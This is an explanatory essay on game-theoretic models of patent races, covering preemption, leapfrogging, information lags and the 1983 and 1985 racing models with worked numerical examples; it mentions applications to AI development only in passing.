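# Preemption and brinkmanship in racing games, from patent races to AI development

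## What a racing game is, and what was believed before 1983

A racing game is a mathematical model of rivals competing for a prize that goes wholly or mostly to whoever finishes first. The standard example is a patent race, in which two firms pursue the same invention. The first to make it wins the exclusive right to sell it, and the other may earn nothing, even if it finishes the same work only a week later. Scientists pursuing the same discovery also race in this sense. Economists built the classic models between 1979 and 1985, largely to learn when such rivalry stays intense and when it ends in monopoly. Since 2016, other researchers have applied the same ideas to rival developers of artificial intelligence.

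A race differs from ordinary competition because the payoff jumps between first and second place. A firm that cuts its costs slightly less than its rival earns slightly less, but a firm that comes second in a patent race can lose everything. Vickers (1985) calls such contests "tournaments" in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis that works through the early models in detail.

Racing models deal with two different decisions, how fast to work and when to make an irreversible move. Vickers illustrates the first with a running race in which running hurts more at higher speed, so each runner has to weigh the pain against the chance of winning. For the second, suppose demand in a market grows until there is room for one more brand. Launching early costs more than launching late, so a firm with no rivals would wait, but a firm with a rival may lose the place if it waits.

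### Threats, plans and dates

The usual solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. This standard is too weak for races because it lets players profit from threats that they would never carry out. A two-move game that Osborne (2004) analyses in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* shows the problem. Person 1 offers person 2 some part of $10, and person 2 either accepts or refuses and leaves both with nothing. If person 2 threatens to refuse anything under $5 and person 1 believes the threat, person 1's best offer is $5. Person 2 never has to act on the threat, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because a person 2 who cares only about money would accept even $1 rather than get nothing.

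The remedy is backward induction, which means solving the last move first, then the move before it given that solution, and so on back to the start. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, strategies are best replies after every possible history, including histories that never occur. In such an equilibrium of the $10 game, person 1 keeps the whole sum, or all but a cent if money comes in whole cents.

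Real people do not play like this. Osborne recounts an experiment in Cologne in which first movers demanded 65% of the money on average, and 69% when they played again a week later; second movers refused almost a fifth of the offers. Perhaps the students cared about fairness or followed habits from daily life, where a reputation for refusing low offers is useful. Either way, the mathematics is correct, but it applies only to players who care only about the stated payoffs and reason through to the end of the game. The same condition applies to results on races that rely on subgame perfection.

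In a precommitment (or "open-loop") equilibrium, players fix their whole plan at the start and cannot respond to later events. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that this can badly distort a race. Suppose one of two firms has a head start, and research is profitable for one firm but not for two. If firms can commit to their plans, there is an equilibrium in which the leader quits and the follower continues, because quitting is the leader's best reply to a rival that will continue no matter what. If firms cannot commit, the follower must have good reason to stay in even if the leader ignores its threat to continue.

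The models account for time with a discount rate and a hazard rate. With a discount rate r, a prize V won at date t is worth V·e^(−rt) today, so at 5% a year a prize of 100 won in ten years is worth about 61 today. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a laboratory's hazard rate for a discovery is a constant x, its chance of success by date t is 1 − e^(−xt) and its average wait is 1/x. At a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the laboratory has an 18% chance of success in the first year and an average wait of five years.

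Rivals can also spend as much competing for a prize as it is worth. Suppose n firms simultaneously choose how much to spend on research. The biggest spender wins a patent worth V, and the others get no refund. No fixed set of sums can be an equilibrium, because a firm that knew what its rivals were spending would either outspend them by a penny or spend nothing. In the solution Vickers gives, each firm picks its sum at random and spends a or less with probability (a/V)^(1/(n−1)). Each firm spends V/n on average, so together they spend an average of V, the full value of the patent, and none of them expects a gain.

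All this assumes that each player wants to be first, as in preemption, where a player acts before a rival to gain the advantage of being first. In a war of attrition, each player wants the other to act or give up first, and both lose by waiting. Brinkmanship is also a contest over who yields, in which a player presses a rival by raising a risk of disaster that both share. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982), a firm that loses the race can copy the invention immediately and for free, and the more profitable copying is, the more slowly every firm works. If copying were exactly as profitable as inventing, and effort were certain to produce an invention, each firm would prefer to copy and the game would have no equilibrium. When discovery depends on luck, firms keep working even if copying is just as profitable, because a firm that waits may find that its rival never succeeds. In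 an analysis of innovation and imitation by Billette de Villemeur, an economist at Lille, attrition occurs when demand growth and volatility are high. When they are low, patent rules that make copying expensive enough can lead to preemption.

### Races without a leader

The first influential game-theoretic models of research took discovery to be a matter of luck that money can improve. In Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and in one of the models of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, each firm pays a lump sum c(x) at the outset and thereby buys a constant hazard rate x. If the hazard rates of all the firms add up to X, a firm can expect

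x·V / (r + X) − c(x).

The first term is the firm's chance of winning, x/X, times the prize discounted for the wait until some firm succeeds. When more firms enter, each buys less research because its chance of winning falls, but total research still rises.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one thing. Their firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when somebody succeeds. Leaving aside a fixed entry fee, the payoff becomes

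[x·V − c(x)] / (r + X),

and the result seems to flip: more rivals now make each firm work harder. Vickers points out that the comparison is between unlike things, a lump sum in one model and a rate of spending in the other. Numbers help. Take a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10% a year and a cost of x²/2 a year. By Vickers's solution a firm alone chooses a hazard rate of 0.36; with one rival each firm chooses 0.70, and with two rivals 0.81. Yet the expected wait for a discovery drops from 2.8 years to about 0.7 when the first rival arrives, so each firm's expected total outlay actually falls a little, from 17.9% of the prize to 17.4%. Firms run harder and for less time.

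In both models a firm chooses its effort once and for all. Reinganum, in papers of 1981 and 1982, let firms vary their effort continuously and base it on how much knowledge every firm had accumulated. In equilibrium, however, effort depends only on time, so firms behave as if they had fixed their plans at the start. Effort also rises over time, but Vickers traced this to two special features of the model, a final date after which research is worthless and the discounting of costs but not the prize. If the prize is also discounted and the final date is moved to infinity, effort settles at the constant rate in Lee and Wilde's model.

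Past knowledge does not affect a firm's chance of success in these models because they all assume that the knowledge needed for the discovery is exponentially distributed. Let e^(−z) be the probability that z units of knowledge are not enough. If a firm already has u units and has not succeeded, the probability that it will still fail with z more is e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z), which does not depend on u. A laboratory that has worked for five years without success therefore has the same chance of a breakthrough as a new one making the same effort.

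Therefore, nobody can be ahead. Nobody has a reason to drop out midway either, at least when the horizon is unlimited, because the race looks the same every day until it suddenly ends, so a race worth entering is worth continuing. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models "memoryless". Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, complained that they contain no notion of progress or leadership, and Vickers thought they were not, strictly speaking, models of races.

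Those who used the assumption knew it was mainly a convenience. Reinganum suggested that it makes sense if researchers know so little about where the answer lies that each further bit of knowledge is as likely as any other to bring success. That might describe a blind search through chemical compounds, but it fits poorly wherever one step of a project builds on the last. Reinganum also warned that fixed and reactive plans would no longer match under a different distribution.

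### Races that the smallest edge decides

A second group of models, including another from Dasgupta and Stiglitz's paper, removed luck. In these models, the more a firm spends, the sooner it makes the invention, so the biggest spender always wins and the race becomes an auction. To avoid the random bidding described earlier, Dasgupta and Stiglitz let an active firm commit its spending before potential entrants choose theirs. The active firm then spends the full value of the patent, and everyone else spends nothing.

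Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), applied the auction to an old worry, that monopolies perpetuate themselves. An incumbent has a market to itself, and a challenger can enter only by winning the patent on a substitute product. If the monopoly is worth 100 and two competing firms would earn 40 each, the challenger will pay up to 40 for the patent. The incumbent would fall from 100 to 40 if it lost, so it will pay up to 60, and it wins by spending just enough to make the challenger's entry unprofitable. It may never use what it has patented. Even if the two competitors could earn 49.9 each, the incumbent would be willing to pay 50.1 and the challenger would still stay out. The result holds as long as one monopolist earns more than two competitors do together, however small the difference.

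Critics challenged the premises. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on a ban on reselling patents, because if owners can sell, an entrant who is better at research always wins the race, though one firm still ends up with the market. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, restored chance to the race and found that the incumbent wins less than half the time. Vickers pointed out that if two separate patents would each let the challenger in, the incumbent in the example must spend 80 to protect 60, so it gives up.

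Vickers also noticed that if the challenger has to commit its money first, it foresees that the incumbent will outbid it and spends nothing, so the incumbent wins for next to nothing. Moving second is therefore better than moving first, which is odd for a model of a race. This happens because each firm can bid only once. Neither firm can pull ahead during the race or respond to a rival that does, so the winner is decided by a stronger interest in the prize, or the right to move first, rather than by progress.

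Neither group of models could account for the ordinary case in which a runner sees a rival far ahead, decides that effort is futile, and lets the rival jog home. Vickers called that story a conjecture. Fudenberg and colleagues placed the existing theory at two extremes. In one, competition never slackens until the discovery. In the other, which they named epsilon-preemption, an arbitrarily small lead makes the rival drop out. Luck could explain the difference, since only the first group of models included it, but that group also assumed that no firm could build and hold a lead. The models of 1979 to 1982 therefore could not settle whether luck or the absence of a lead kept the rivals competing.

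## 1983: When a small head start ends a patent race

In June 1983, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole published three small models in the *European Economic Review* that cover cases between these extremes. Gilbert and Stiglitz had already worked on races that the smallest advantage decides. The four now asked what conditions epsilon-preemption requires and what would keep a follower in the race.

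Whether a small head start ends a patent race depends on whether leapfrogging is possible, meaning that a follower can overtake the leader in accumulated progress. A follower that still knows less than the leader can also get lucky and make the discovery first, but Fudenberg and colleagues argue that this chance is not enough to keep it in the race. A follower competes only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. If the leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end, the follower should give up, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

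### A race in which nobody can catch up

Suppose that a firm with experience w, measured as time spent on the project, makes the discovery at a hazard rate μ(w) that rises with w. Every firm works at the same fixed speed and pays c per unit of time. The first to make the discovery gets a patent worth V, and a firm that stops work cannot rejoin the race.

A firm with experience w therefore expects to earn μ(w)V − c per unit of time. This is negative for a beginner and positive for a veteran, so research is an investment with the losses at the front. Let m(t) be the hazard that a firm has run up in total after working for time t, so that e^(−m(t)) is the chance that it has still found nothing. The result needs two conditions. A firm that has the field to itself must expect a profit,

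∫ e^(−rt − m(t)) · [μ(t)V − c] dt > 0,

and two firms that start together and never quit must each expect a loss,

∫ e^(−rt − 2m(t)) · [μ(t)V − c] dt < 0,

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The formulas differ only in the 2. With two firms at work the race tends to end sooner, so each firm has less chance of reaching the profitable years.

If these conditions hold and one firm enters before the other, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium (Proposition 1 of the paper). In it, the early firm works until it makes the discovery and the late firm never starts, no matter how short the head start is.

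Suppose a firm's hazard rate equals its years of experience, so it is 0.5 per year after six months and 1 per year after twelve. Research costs $1 million a year, the patent is worth $1.5 million, and discounting is small enough to ignore. A firm alone needs 1.25 years on average and expects a profit of about $250,000. If two firms start together, the race ends after 0.89 years on average, so each spends an average of $890,000 for an even chance at the patent and expects to lose about $140,000.

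Suppose one firm has a five-week head start. If neither firm ever quit, the late firm would win 46% of the time and lose $150,000 on average, while the early firm would lose about $25,000. Each firm would therefore like the other to leave at the outset, and it is not obvious that the late firm has to be the one that does.

Both firms gain experience at the same rate, but the early firm's prospects improve first. About 11 days after the late firm starts, the early firm reaches the point where it would break even against a rival that never quit, so from then on it has no reason to leave. The late firm would not reach its own break-even point until about nine weeks in. It therefore quits on day 11, when it faces an expected loss of about $120,000 against a rival that is certain to stay.

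Both firms can foresee this. On day 10 the early firm knows that it needs to hold on for only one more day to have the race to itself, so it will not quit on day 10 either. The late firm therefore has no reason to stay in on day 10, and the same reasoning applies to day 9 and so on back to the first day. Nor can the late firm profit from entering for a few weeks and then leaving, because research loses money in those weeks, so it stays out.

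Fudenberg and colleagues show the argument in a diagram. A curve gives the experience a firm needs, for each level of its rival's experience, to break even if both continue to the end. The other firm's curve is the same with the axes swapped. When both firms work, their joint position moves along a line with a slope of one, because the gap between them stays the same. This line always meets the leader's curve before the follower's, and the size of the lead affects only how far apart the two crossings are. In the example, a one-day lead brings the leader to its break-even point about a day and a half before the follower, which is enough to end the race.

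This settles a question the earlier models had left open, by showing that luck in the discovery itself does not keep a follower in a race. Discovery is still a matter of luck here, yet the late firm gives up a 46% chance of winning and competition disappears.

The proposition applies only where the prize is too small for both firms to expect a profit from racing. If the patent in the example were worth $2 million, the late firm would expect a profit of about $78,000 even against a rival that never quits, so it would enter. The leader must also be able to protect its lead, which the fixed speed of research guarantees. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) cites the sequencing of the human genome as a race in which the laggard did not give way. Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, when it was well behind. Research speed was not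 fixed in that race. The project moved its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster during 1999, but by Doraszelski's account Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000.

### A breakthrough halfway

Many projects first test whether an idea works and then work out how to turn it into a product. In 1981, Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman modelled research as a series of such stages. Fudenberg and colleagues turned the stages into a race, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, credit them with introducing the multistage patent race. In the two-stage 1983 model, a firm must make a preliminary invention, which becomes public knowledge at once, before it can begin work on the patentable design.

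Take the simplest version first, in which experience does not matter within a stage. Let the patent be worth 100 and the discount rate be 10% a year. Each stage has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and research costs 25 a year in the first stage and 10 a year in the second. In general, if the second stage has a hazard rate θ and a cost c, a firm alone in it expects

(θV − c) / (r + θ),

and if both firms are in it each expects

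(θV − c) / (r + 2θ).

Here that comes to 66.7 for a firm alone and 36.4 for each of two.

Suppose one firm has made the preliminary invention and the other has not. The laggard has a hazard rate of 0.5 for reaching the second stage, which would be worth 36.4 to it, so its work has an expected return of 18.2 a year. The work costs 25 a year, so the laggard quits and leaves the second stage to the leader. At the start, therefore, the firms are competing for a preliminary invention worth 66.7. At a hazard rate of 0.5, each firm's work has an expected return of 33.3 a year, more than it costs, so both enter and each expects a gain of 7.6. If neither firm ever quit, each would expect to lose 1.5, so both enter only because they know the laggard will quit after the first stage.

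In this version neither firm can be ahead during the first stage, so the example shows competition but no overtaking. Overtaking becomes possible if the first-stage hazard rate rises with experience, as it did in the one-stage race, and one firm starts earlier. The late firm is then less likely to make the preliminary invention first. If it gets lucky and does, its chance of finishing the project jumps above that of the rival still in the first stage, and the original leader may be the one to quit.

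Whether the leader quits depends on how much it has already learned. After its rival completes the first stage, a firm carries on only if its own first-stage experience has reached a threshold, w*, because its breakthrough is then likely to come soon. If the hazard rate levels off too low, w* is infinite and a firm that loses the first stage always gives up. By Proposition 2, the race again has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader always works unless the follower makes the preliminary invention before the leader has accumulated w*.

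The follower can do one of three things, depending on costs, hazard rates and the length of the head start. It may stay out from the beginning, which is epsilon-preemption again. It may work until the leader has accumulated w*, then leave if neither firm has made the preliminary invention. Or it may keep working and quit only if the leader makes the preliminary invention while the follower has less than w*.

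In the second of these patterns, the follower tries for a while and then stops, even though it is learning all the time and its hazard rate is rising. It stops because its prize shrinks. An early breakthrough drives the leader out and gives the follower the second stage alone, but once the leader has passed w*, a breakthrough only begins a contest with a rival that will not leave. That rival is also increasingly likely to make the breakthrough itself. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this to a one-stage race for a patent that will lose its value at a known date because a substitute is coming. In that race, too, a follower that takes part at all eventually stops.

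Both the amount of luck and when it occurs in the project matter. In the one-stage race, luck could end the contest but could not change who was ahead, whereas a random breakthrough halfway through can change who is ahead while the prize is still unclaimed. The breakthrough must also be public, because a rival cannot give up in response to something it doesn't know about.

Two stages do not guarantee competition, though. Roger Guesnerie and Patrick Rey suggested a counterexample to the four authors. If whoever completes the first stage is sure to face no rival in the second, completing the first stage is like winning a patent worth the expected profit of the second. If firms can also spend heavily enough in the first stage to use up that value, the race for it behaves like a one-stage race, and even the smallest lead decides it at the start.

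### A race with a delay in seeing the rival

The remaining model is a deterministic race, in which effort always produces progress. The follower can still hope to win because of an information lag, the delay before a player sees what a rival has done.

Two firms race to complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step (walk) at a cost of c1, or take two steps (sprint) at a cost of c2. Sprinting costs more than twice as much as walking (c2 > 2c1), so a firm with no rival would always walk. The first firm to finish wins a prize worth V. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further in total wins, and a coin toss decides an exact tie. Half the prize is worth more than the cost of sprinting for one period. Firms do not discount future payoffs, but they prefer to collect the same reward sooner.

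At the start of each period, both firms know each other's exact position, but each must choose its effort without knowing the other's choice. If the leader chooses low effort and its rival chooses high effort, the rival may therefore draw level before the leader can respond.

Such a race can be solved by working backward from the finish. Let V = 20, c1 = 1 and c2 = 3, with the firms level and one or two steps left. If both sprint, both finish, and each pays 3 for a half chance at 20, which is worth 10 − 3 = 7. A firm that walked instead would lose to a sprinting rival, for a payoff of −1, so both sprint. With three or four steps left, they need two periods of sprinting, and the value to each is 10 − 6 = 4. With five or six steps, it is 10 − 9 = 1. With seven or eight, it would be −2, so level firms do not sprint with certainty at that distance.

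Over six steps, the two sprinting firms together pay 18 for a prize of 20 and finish in three periods. One firm alone would have paid 6 and taken six periods.

Now suppose one firm is a step ahead, with three steps left while its rival has four. No pair of definite choices is stable. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would walk. But if the follower expected the leader to walk, it would sprint and draw level. A leader that expected this would sprint too, and the follower would then be better off quitting, in which case the leader would walk. In equilibrium, each firm chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

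The leader must walk with a probability p that leaves the follower indifferent about sprinting. A sprint costs the follower 3 and helps only if the leader walks, in which case the firms are level with two steps left, a position worth 7. The follower is therefore indifferent when 7p = 3, so p = 3/7.

The leader's indifference fixes the follower's odds in turn. If the leader sprints, it ends up with 16 when the follower quits and 14 when the follower sprints as well. If it walks, it ends up with 17 when the follower quits, but only 6 when the follower draws level. Let q be the probability that the follower quits. The leader is indifferent when

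16q + 14(1 − q) = 17q + 6(1 − q),

which gives q = 8/9. The leader expects 15.8 and the follower expects nothing, since quitting, which is worth zero, is one of the choices between which it is indifferent.

The same calculation works at other distances:

| Steps left, leader and follower | Leader walks | Follower quits | Leader's value | Follower's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3/10 | 4/5 | 17 | 0 |
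| 2 and 3 | 3/7 | 11/12 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3/7 | 8/9 | 15.8 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 3/4 | 11/12 | 14.9 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 88/97 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | always | always | 14 | 0 |

In the last row, the follower could at best catch up with the leader with five steps left. That position is worth only 1, and reaching it costs 3, so the follower does not try. The leader is slightly better off in this row than one step closer to the finish, where a follower might still compete.

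A follower two steps behind always quits. Even if it sprints while the leader walks, it will still be one step behind at the end of the period. That position is worth nothing, so the follower can never earn back what the sprint cost. The leader then finishes alone at the cheap walking pace. If it has three steps left, it keeps 17 of the prize of 20.

Proposition 3 generalizes this pattern, and its proof is by induction on the number of steps the leader has left. The induction hypothesis is that, up to some distance from the finish, level firms sprint, so each position is worth half the prize minus the cost of sprinting home; a follower's position is worth zero; and being a step ahead instead of level is worth at least V/2. One step further out, a level firm that walks while its rival sprints falls behind and gets nothing, so both still sprint. With a one-step gap, the circle of replies described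 above again leads to random choices. With a wider gap, the follower cannot draw level in one period, so it quits. All three statements therefore hold at this distance too, and the argument repeats until sprinting home would cost each firm more than half the prize.

Beyond that distance, the details depend on the costs, and for some costs there is more than one equilibrium. Firms that are level generally choose their research effort at random. Once one firm gets ahead, the others soon drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race that begins level as a burst of research followed by the emergence of a monopolist. On average, the firms spend as much during the burst as the monopoly will earn in profit.

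In the example, the lag preserves little competition once one side is ahead. When the leader has three steps left and the follower has four, the follower draws level in the next period only if it sprints and the leader walks, which happens in one race in 21. Even then, it has to win a coin toss at the finish. Counting its later chances as well, it wins about 2.6% of the time. The follower stays in the race instead of giving up at once, as it would under epsilon-preemption, but its chance of winning is fairly close to zero.

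### A larger prize, a shorter delay

A bigger prize doesn't help the follower. It makes catching up more tempting, so the leader guards its lead more closely. If V rises from 20 to 32 and the costs stay the same, drawing level with two steps to go is worth 16 − 3 = 13 instead of 7. The follower is then indifferent only if the leader walks with probability 3/13, so the leader walks 23% of the time instead of 43%.

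Fudenberg and colleagues write that a larger prize also raises the follower's expected effort and makes leapfrogging more likely. At this position, their formula gives the opposite result. The probability that the follower quits rises from 8/9 to 14/15, its average effort falls, and its chance of eventually winning drops from about 2.6% to about 0.8%. This happens because the leader has more to lose by walking, so a smaller threat from the follower is enough to keep it indifferent. Their claim does hold further back in the race. When the leader has six steps left and the follower has seven, the follower always quits if the prize is 20 but sometimes tries to catch up if it is 32. A larger prize therefore makes competition start earlier in the race and makes it more one-sided near the end.

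It also lengthens the sprint between firms that are level, from the last six steps to the last ten. Over those ten steps, the two firms would together spend 30 competing for a prize of 32. In this model, the extra spending only makes the invention arrive sooner. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that making a patent more valuable, for instance by extending its life, is wasteful here unless society gains enough from having the invention sooner.

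The length of the delay has a simpler effect, which is that a shorter delay lets a smaller lead end the race. Suppose that firms can see each other's progress twice as often. To keep the race otherwise the same, let a firm cover half a step at a cost of c1/2, or a whole step at a cost of c2/2, in each of the new, shorter periods. Level firms still sprint the same distance at the same total cost. But a sprinting follower can now gain only half a step on a walking leader before the leader notices and responds. A follower one step behind is now as badly placed as a follower two steps behind was before, so it quits.

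So halving the delay halves the largest gap at which followers still compete, and halving it again reduces that gap to a quarter of a step. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the gap, until a follower competes only if it is exactly level, which is epsilon-preemption again. Followers inside the narrower gap also become more likely to quit. In the example with a prize of 20, after a single halving of the delay, a follower half a step behind a leader three steps from the end quits about 96% of the time.

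In a race without luck, the follower therefore has only this delay to exploit. A firm that can hide its efforts for a month can gain at most a month's worth of ground before its rival reacts. Perfect information about a rival's research lets the leader in this race scare that rival off and then slow down, contrary to the common intuition that good information about rivals makes markets more competitive.

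### What the results depend on

Later summaries have tended to report only the starkest result. Doraszelski lists the 1983 paper with the deterministic multistage models that end in epsilon-preemption, but none of its three models fits that description very well. The race decided by a head start has a single stage and random discovery, and the two-stage race is also random. In the deterministic race, a close follower stays in contention as long as there is a delay.

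Vickers had a more basic complaint about the race with a delay. He compared it with a model in which two players, who may differ in ability and eagerness, take turns to move, and he found the threats that drive the loser out hard to see in the 1983 version. He also argued that two firms work at the same time in that version only because they choose at random, not for any basic economic reason. That is a fair description when the gap is one step, but firms that are level and near the finish both sprint with certainty, because they move at the same moment and neither can get its effort in first.

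In Fudenberg and colleagues' race, the follower's value is zero in every position behind the leader. They thought this result captured something important, but they did not want to insist that arbitrarily small disadvantages always make a position worthless. A follower can expect a profit if discovery is uncertain enough and firms learn about each other after a long enough delay. If the delay is endless, firms never learn anything about each other and might as well fix their plans at the start. Lee and Wilde's race is an example of this extreme case, and several firms in it can make money at the same time. Fudenberg and colleagues say it would be easy to give one of those firms a head start without reducing the others' value to zero. But they expected the main results of the race with a delay to hold if discovery were only a little random.

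All three models also assume that the firms are equally good at research. Identical firms can each work out the other's costs and rewards from their own, and every step of the backward reasoning uses that knowledge. In the one-stage race, the late firm quits on the first day because it knows the day on which its rival will become impossible to dislodge. If abilities differ, the paper notes, it is no longer reasonable to suppose that each firm knows its rival's payoffs. A firm might then stay in a losing race for some time because it does not yet know that it is losing, and the weaker or less motivated firms would drop out one by one. An observer would see several firms compete until one remained, much as in the two-stage race, but without any leapfrogging.

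## 1985: Why one player gives up at the start

The firms in the 1983 models differed only in how much progress they had made. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) also lets rivals differ in how much they value the prize, how heavily they discount the future and how much progress they make for a given amount of spending. Harris and Vickers wanted to know exactly how far ahead one rival has to be before the other gives up. According to Vickers, the two Oxford economists had a first version by February 1983, some months before they learned of the work by Fudenberg and colleagues.

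The race is deterministic. Two players start at known distances from a finishing line, and the first to reach it takes the whole prize. They take turns, and on each turn a player sees both positions and chooses how much to spend. Each amount buys a known distance, and the money cannot be recovered. As in the 1983 race with a delay, covering the same distance faster normally costs more, so a player with no rival would go more slowly.

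In a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this race, at most one of the two players ever spends anything. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. The rival can affect the winner's pace only at the winner's first move.

### Thirty-six starting positions

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a small version that Vijay Krishna suggested and Osborne worked out. Each player values the prize at between 6 and 7. At its turn, a player can stay put, take one step at a cost of 1, or sprint two steps at a cost of 4. If both stay put on consecutive turns, the race ends and nobody gets the prize.

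The reasoning works backward from the end of the race. If both players are within two steps of the finish line, whoever has the move should finish at once, because otherwise the rival will finish on the next turn. This holds even if finishing takes a sprint, since a sprint costs 4 and the prize is worth at least 6.

Suppose player 1 is still two steps from the finish, but player 2 is now three steps away. Player 2 cannot finish in one turn, and if it moves closer, player 1 will finish first. Moving would cost player 2 something without winning it the race, so it stays put no matter who moves first. Player 1 can then take one step at a time, for a total cost of 2, instead of taking both steps in one turn at a cost of 4.

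When both players are three steps from the line, the player with the move takes one step and the other gives up, because it now faces the hopeless position just described. When both are four steps away, one step is not enough, because the rival would then sprint, leaving itself two steps from the line and the first mover three. The first mover therefore sprints once and walks the last two steps, spending 6 in all.

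In the table, "1" or "2" means that this player wins whoever moves first, and "first" means that the first mover wins.

| Player 2's steps left | Player 1 has 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | first | first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | first | first | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | first | first | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | first | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | first |

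A player with six steps left against a rival with five has no good move. Sprinting to four steps would secure the race, but the player would spend 8 by the finish, more than the prize is worth. Taking a single step would leave both players five steps away, with the rival to move. A player more than six steps away never starts, because even an unopposed walk would cost at least 7.

The order of moves matters in only 10 of the 36 positions. If player 1 moves first, competition makes the winner hurry in just four of them, and only for one turn. In those four, player 1 has two or four steps left and player 2 is level or one step closer to the finish.

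### Safety zones and trigger zones

Harris and Vickers define a player's "safety zone" as the positions from which it wins no matter who moves first, and "trigger zones" as the positions from which whoever moves first wins. To find these zones in the general race, they define a series of critical distances for each player. The first, C₁, is the furthest the player could travel in a single move without spending more than the prize is worth to it. The second, C₂, is the greatest distance from which it could get within C₁ of the finish in one move, then finish at its own pace without losing money overall. The later distances follow the same rule.

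In symbols, as long as the distances keep growing,

Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁ = w(ρ · Ω(Cₙ₋₁)),

where Ω(Cₙ₋₁) is what an unopposed run from Cₙ₋₁ would be worth to the player, ρ discounts that value by one turn, and w converts money spent in one move into distance. A player will pay up to the whole value of having the race to itself in order to get the race to itself. In Osborne's race, where nobody can take more than two steps at once, the critical distances are 2, 4, 5 and 6, and they mark the edges of the blocks in the table.

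A player is safe if, for some n, it is within its own nth critical distance and its rival is beyond the rival's nth. If both are between the same two critical distances in their respective series, the position is in a trigger zone. The proof works outwards from the finish, as the small example did. In each trigger zone, the player with the move goes straight to a safe position, because otherwise the rival would do so next. For a player outside the zone, jumping past it would cost too much, and stepping into it would let the opponent make the winning move. That player therefore spends nothing.

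Payoffs jump at the finishing line, so the usual theorem that such games have an equilibrium does not apply. Carmona (2003) proved in *On Games of Perfect Information* that this race still has one.

The zones shift when the players value the prize differently. Osborne (2023), in *Solution manual for An Introduction to Game Theory*, keeps player 1's prize at between 6 and 7 but lowers player 2's to between 4 and 5. Player 2's critical distances shrink to 2, 3 and 4. When both players have four steps to go, player 1 now wins whoever moves first, whereas the first mover won when the prizes were equal. If player 2 takes one step, player 1 sprints to safety. Player 2 could secure the race by sprinting first, but winning that way would cost it 6 in total for a prize worth less than 5. Player 2 therefore doesn't move, and player 1 finishes one step at a time at a total cost of 4, instead of the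 6 it would have needed against a rival who valued the prize equally.

Player 1 can now also win from behind. If it has six steps left and player 2 has five, player 2 will not pay 5 for its smaller prize, so player 1 takes the six steps unopposed. When the prizes were equal, player 2 won from that position.

The trigger zones are awkward because a real race has no official first mover. Harris and Vickers showed that under plausible conditions these zones vanish as turns become shorter. If the cost of running per unit of time is the square of the speed, a player that spends the entire prize V in one turn of length d covers a distance of √(V·d), and no trigger zone is wider than this. Cutting the turn to a hundredth of its length therefore cuts this maximum width to a tenth. In the limit, a single boundary separates the two safety zones, and unless the players start exactly on it, one of them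 has no effective rival. Shortening the information lag in the 1983 race had a similar effect.

With this cost of speed and equal discount rates, the boundary is a straight line. Player 1, at distance X with a prize worth V₁, beats player 2, at distance Y with a prize worth V₂, if

X / √V₁ < Y / √V₂,

provided that the run is worth making at all. A player that values the prize four times as highly can therefore start almost twice as far away and still drive its rival out. Vickers also gives a straight line for unequal discount rates, but it does not solve his equation unless the rates are equal. The correct boundary bends. Patience hardly matters close to the finish and helps more the further there is to go.

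These factors often favour the same firm. In an example from Vickers, an established firm and a newcomer compete for a patent on a new product. The established firm already has a sales network, while the newcomer would have to build one, so the patent is worth more to the established firm. The established firm may also be better at research and may borrow more cheaply, which lowers its discount rate. The newcomer may then not compete, even if it starts nearer to the invention.

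### Threats that nobody carries out

When each player has three steps to go in Osborne's race and player 1 moves first, player 1 takes one step at a time and finishes at a total cost of 3, while player 2 does nothing. Player 1 can move this slowly only because it would speed up if it had to. If player 2 responded to player 1's first step by taking a step of its own, player 1 would take its remaining two steps at once, spending 5 in all and still making a profit. Player 2 foresees this and stays put, so player 1 never has to speed up.

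Player 1's threat to sprint is credible even if carrying it out would leave player 1 worse off than if it had never entered. Osborne shows this using the race with four steps each and equal prizes. Player 1 opens with a sprint and has spent 4. Suppose player 2 then makes a mistake and sprints too, leaving both players two steps from the line with player 1 to move. If player 1 sprints again, it will have spent 8 on a prize worth less than 7. It should still sprint, because the first 4 is gone either way and a further 4 buys the whole prize. If the prize is worth 6.5, player 1 ends up 1.5 down if it sprints and 4 down if it quits.

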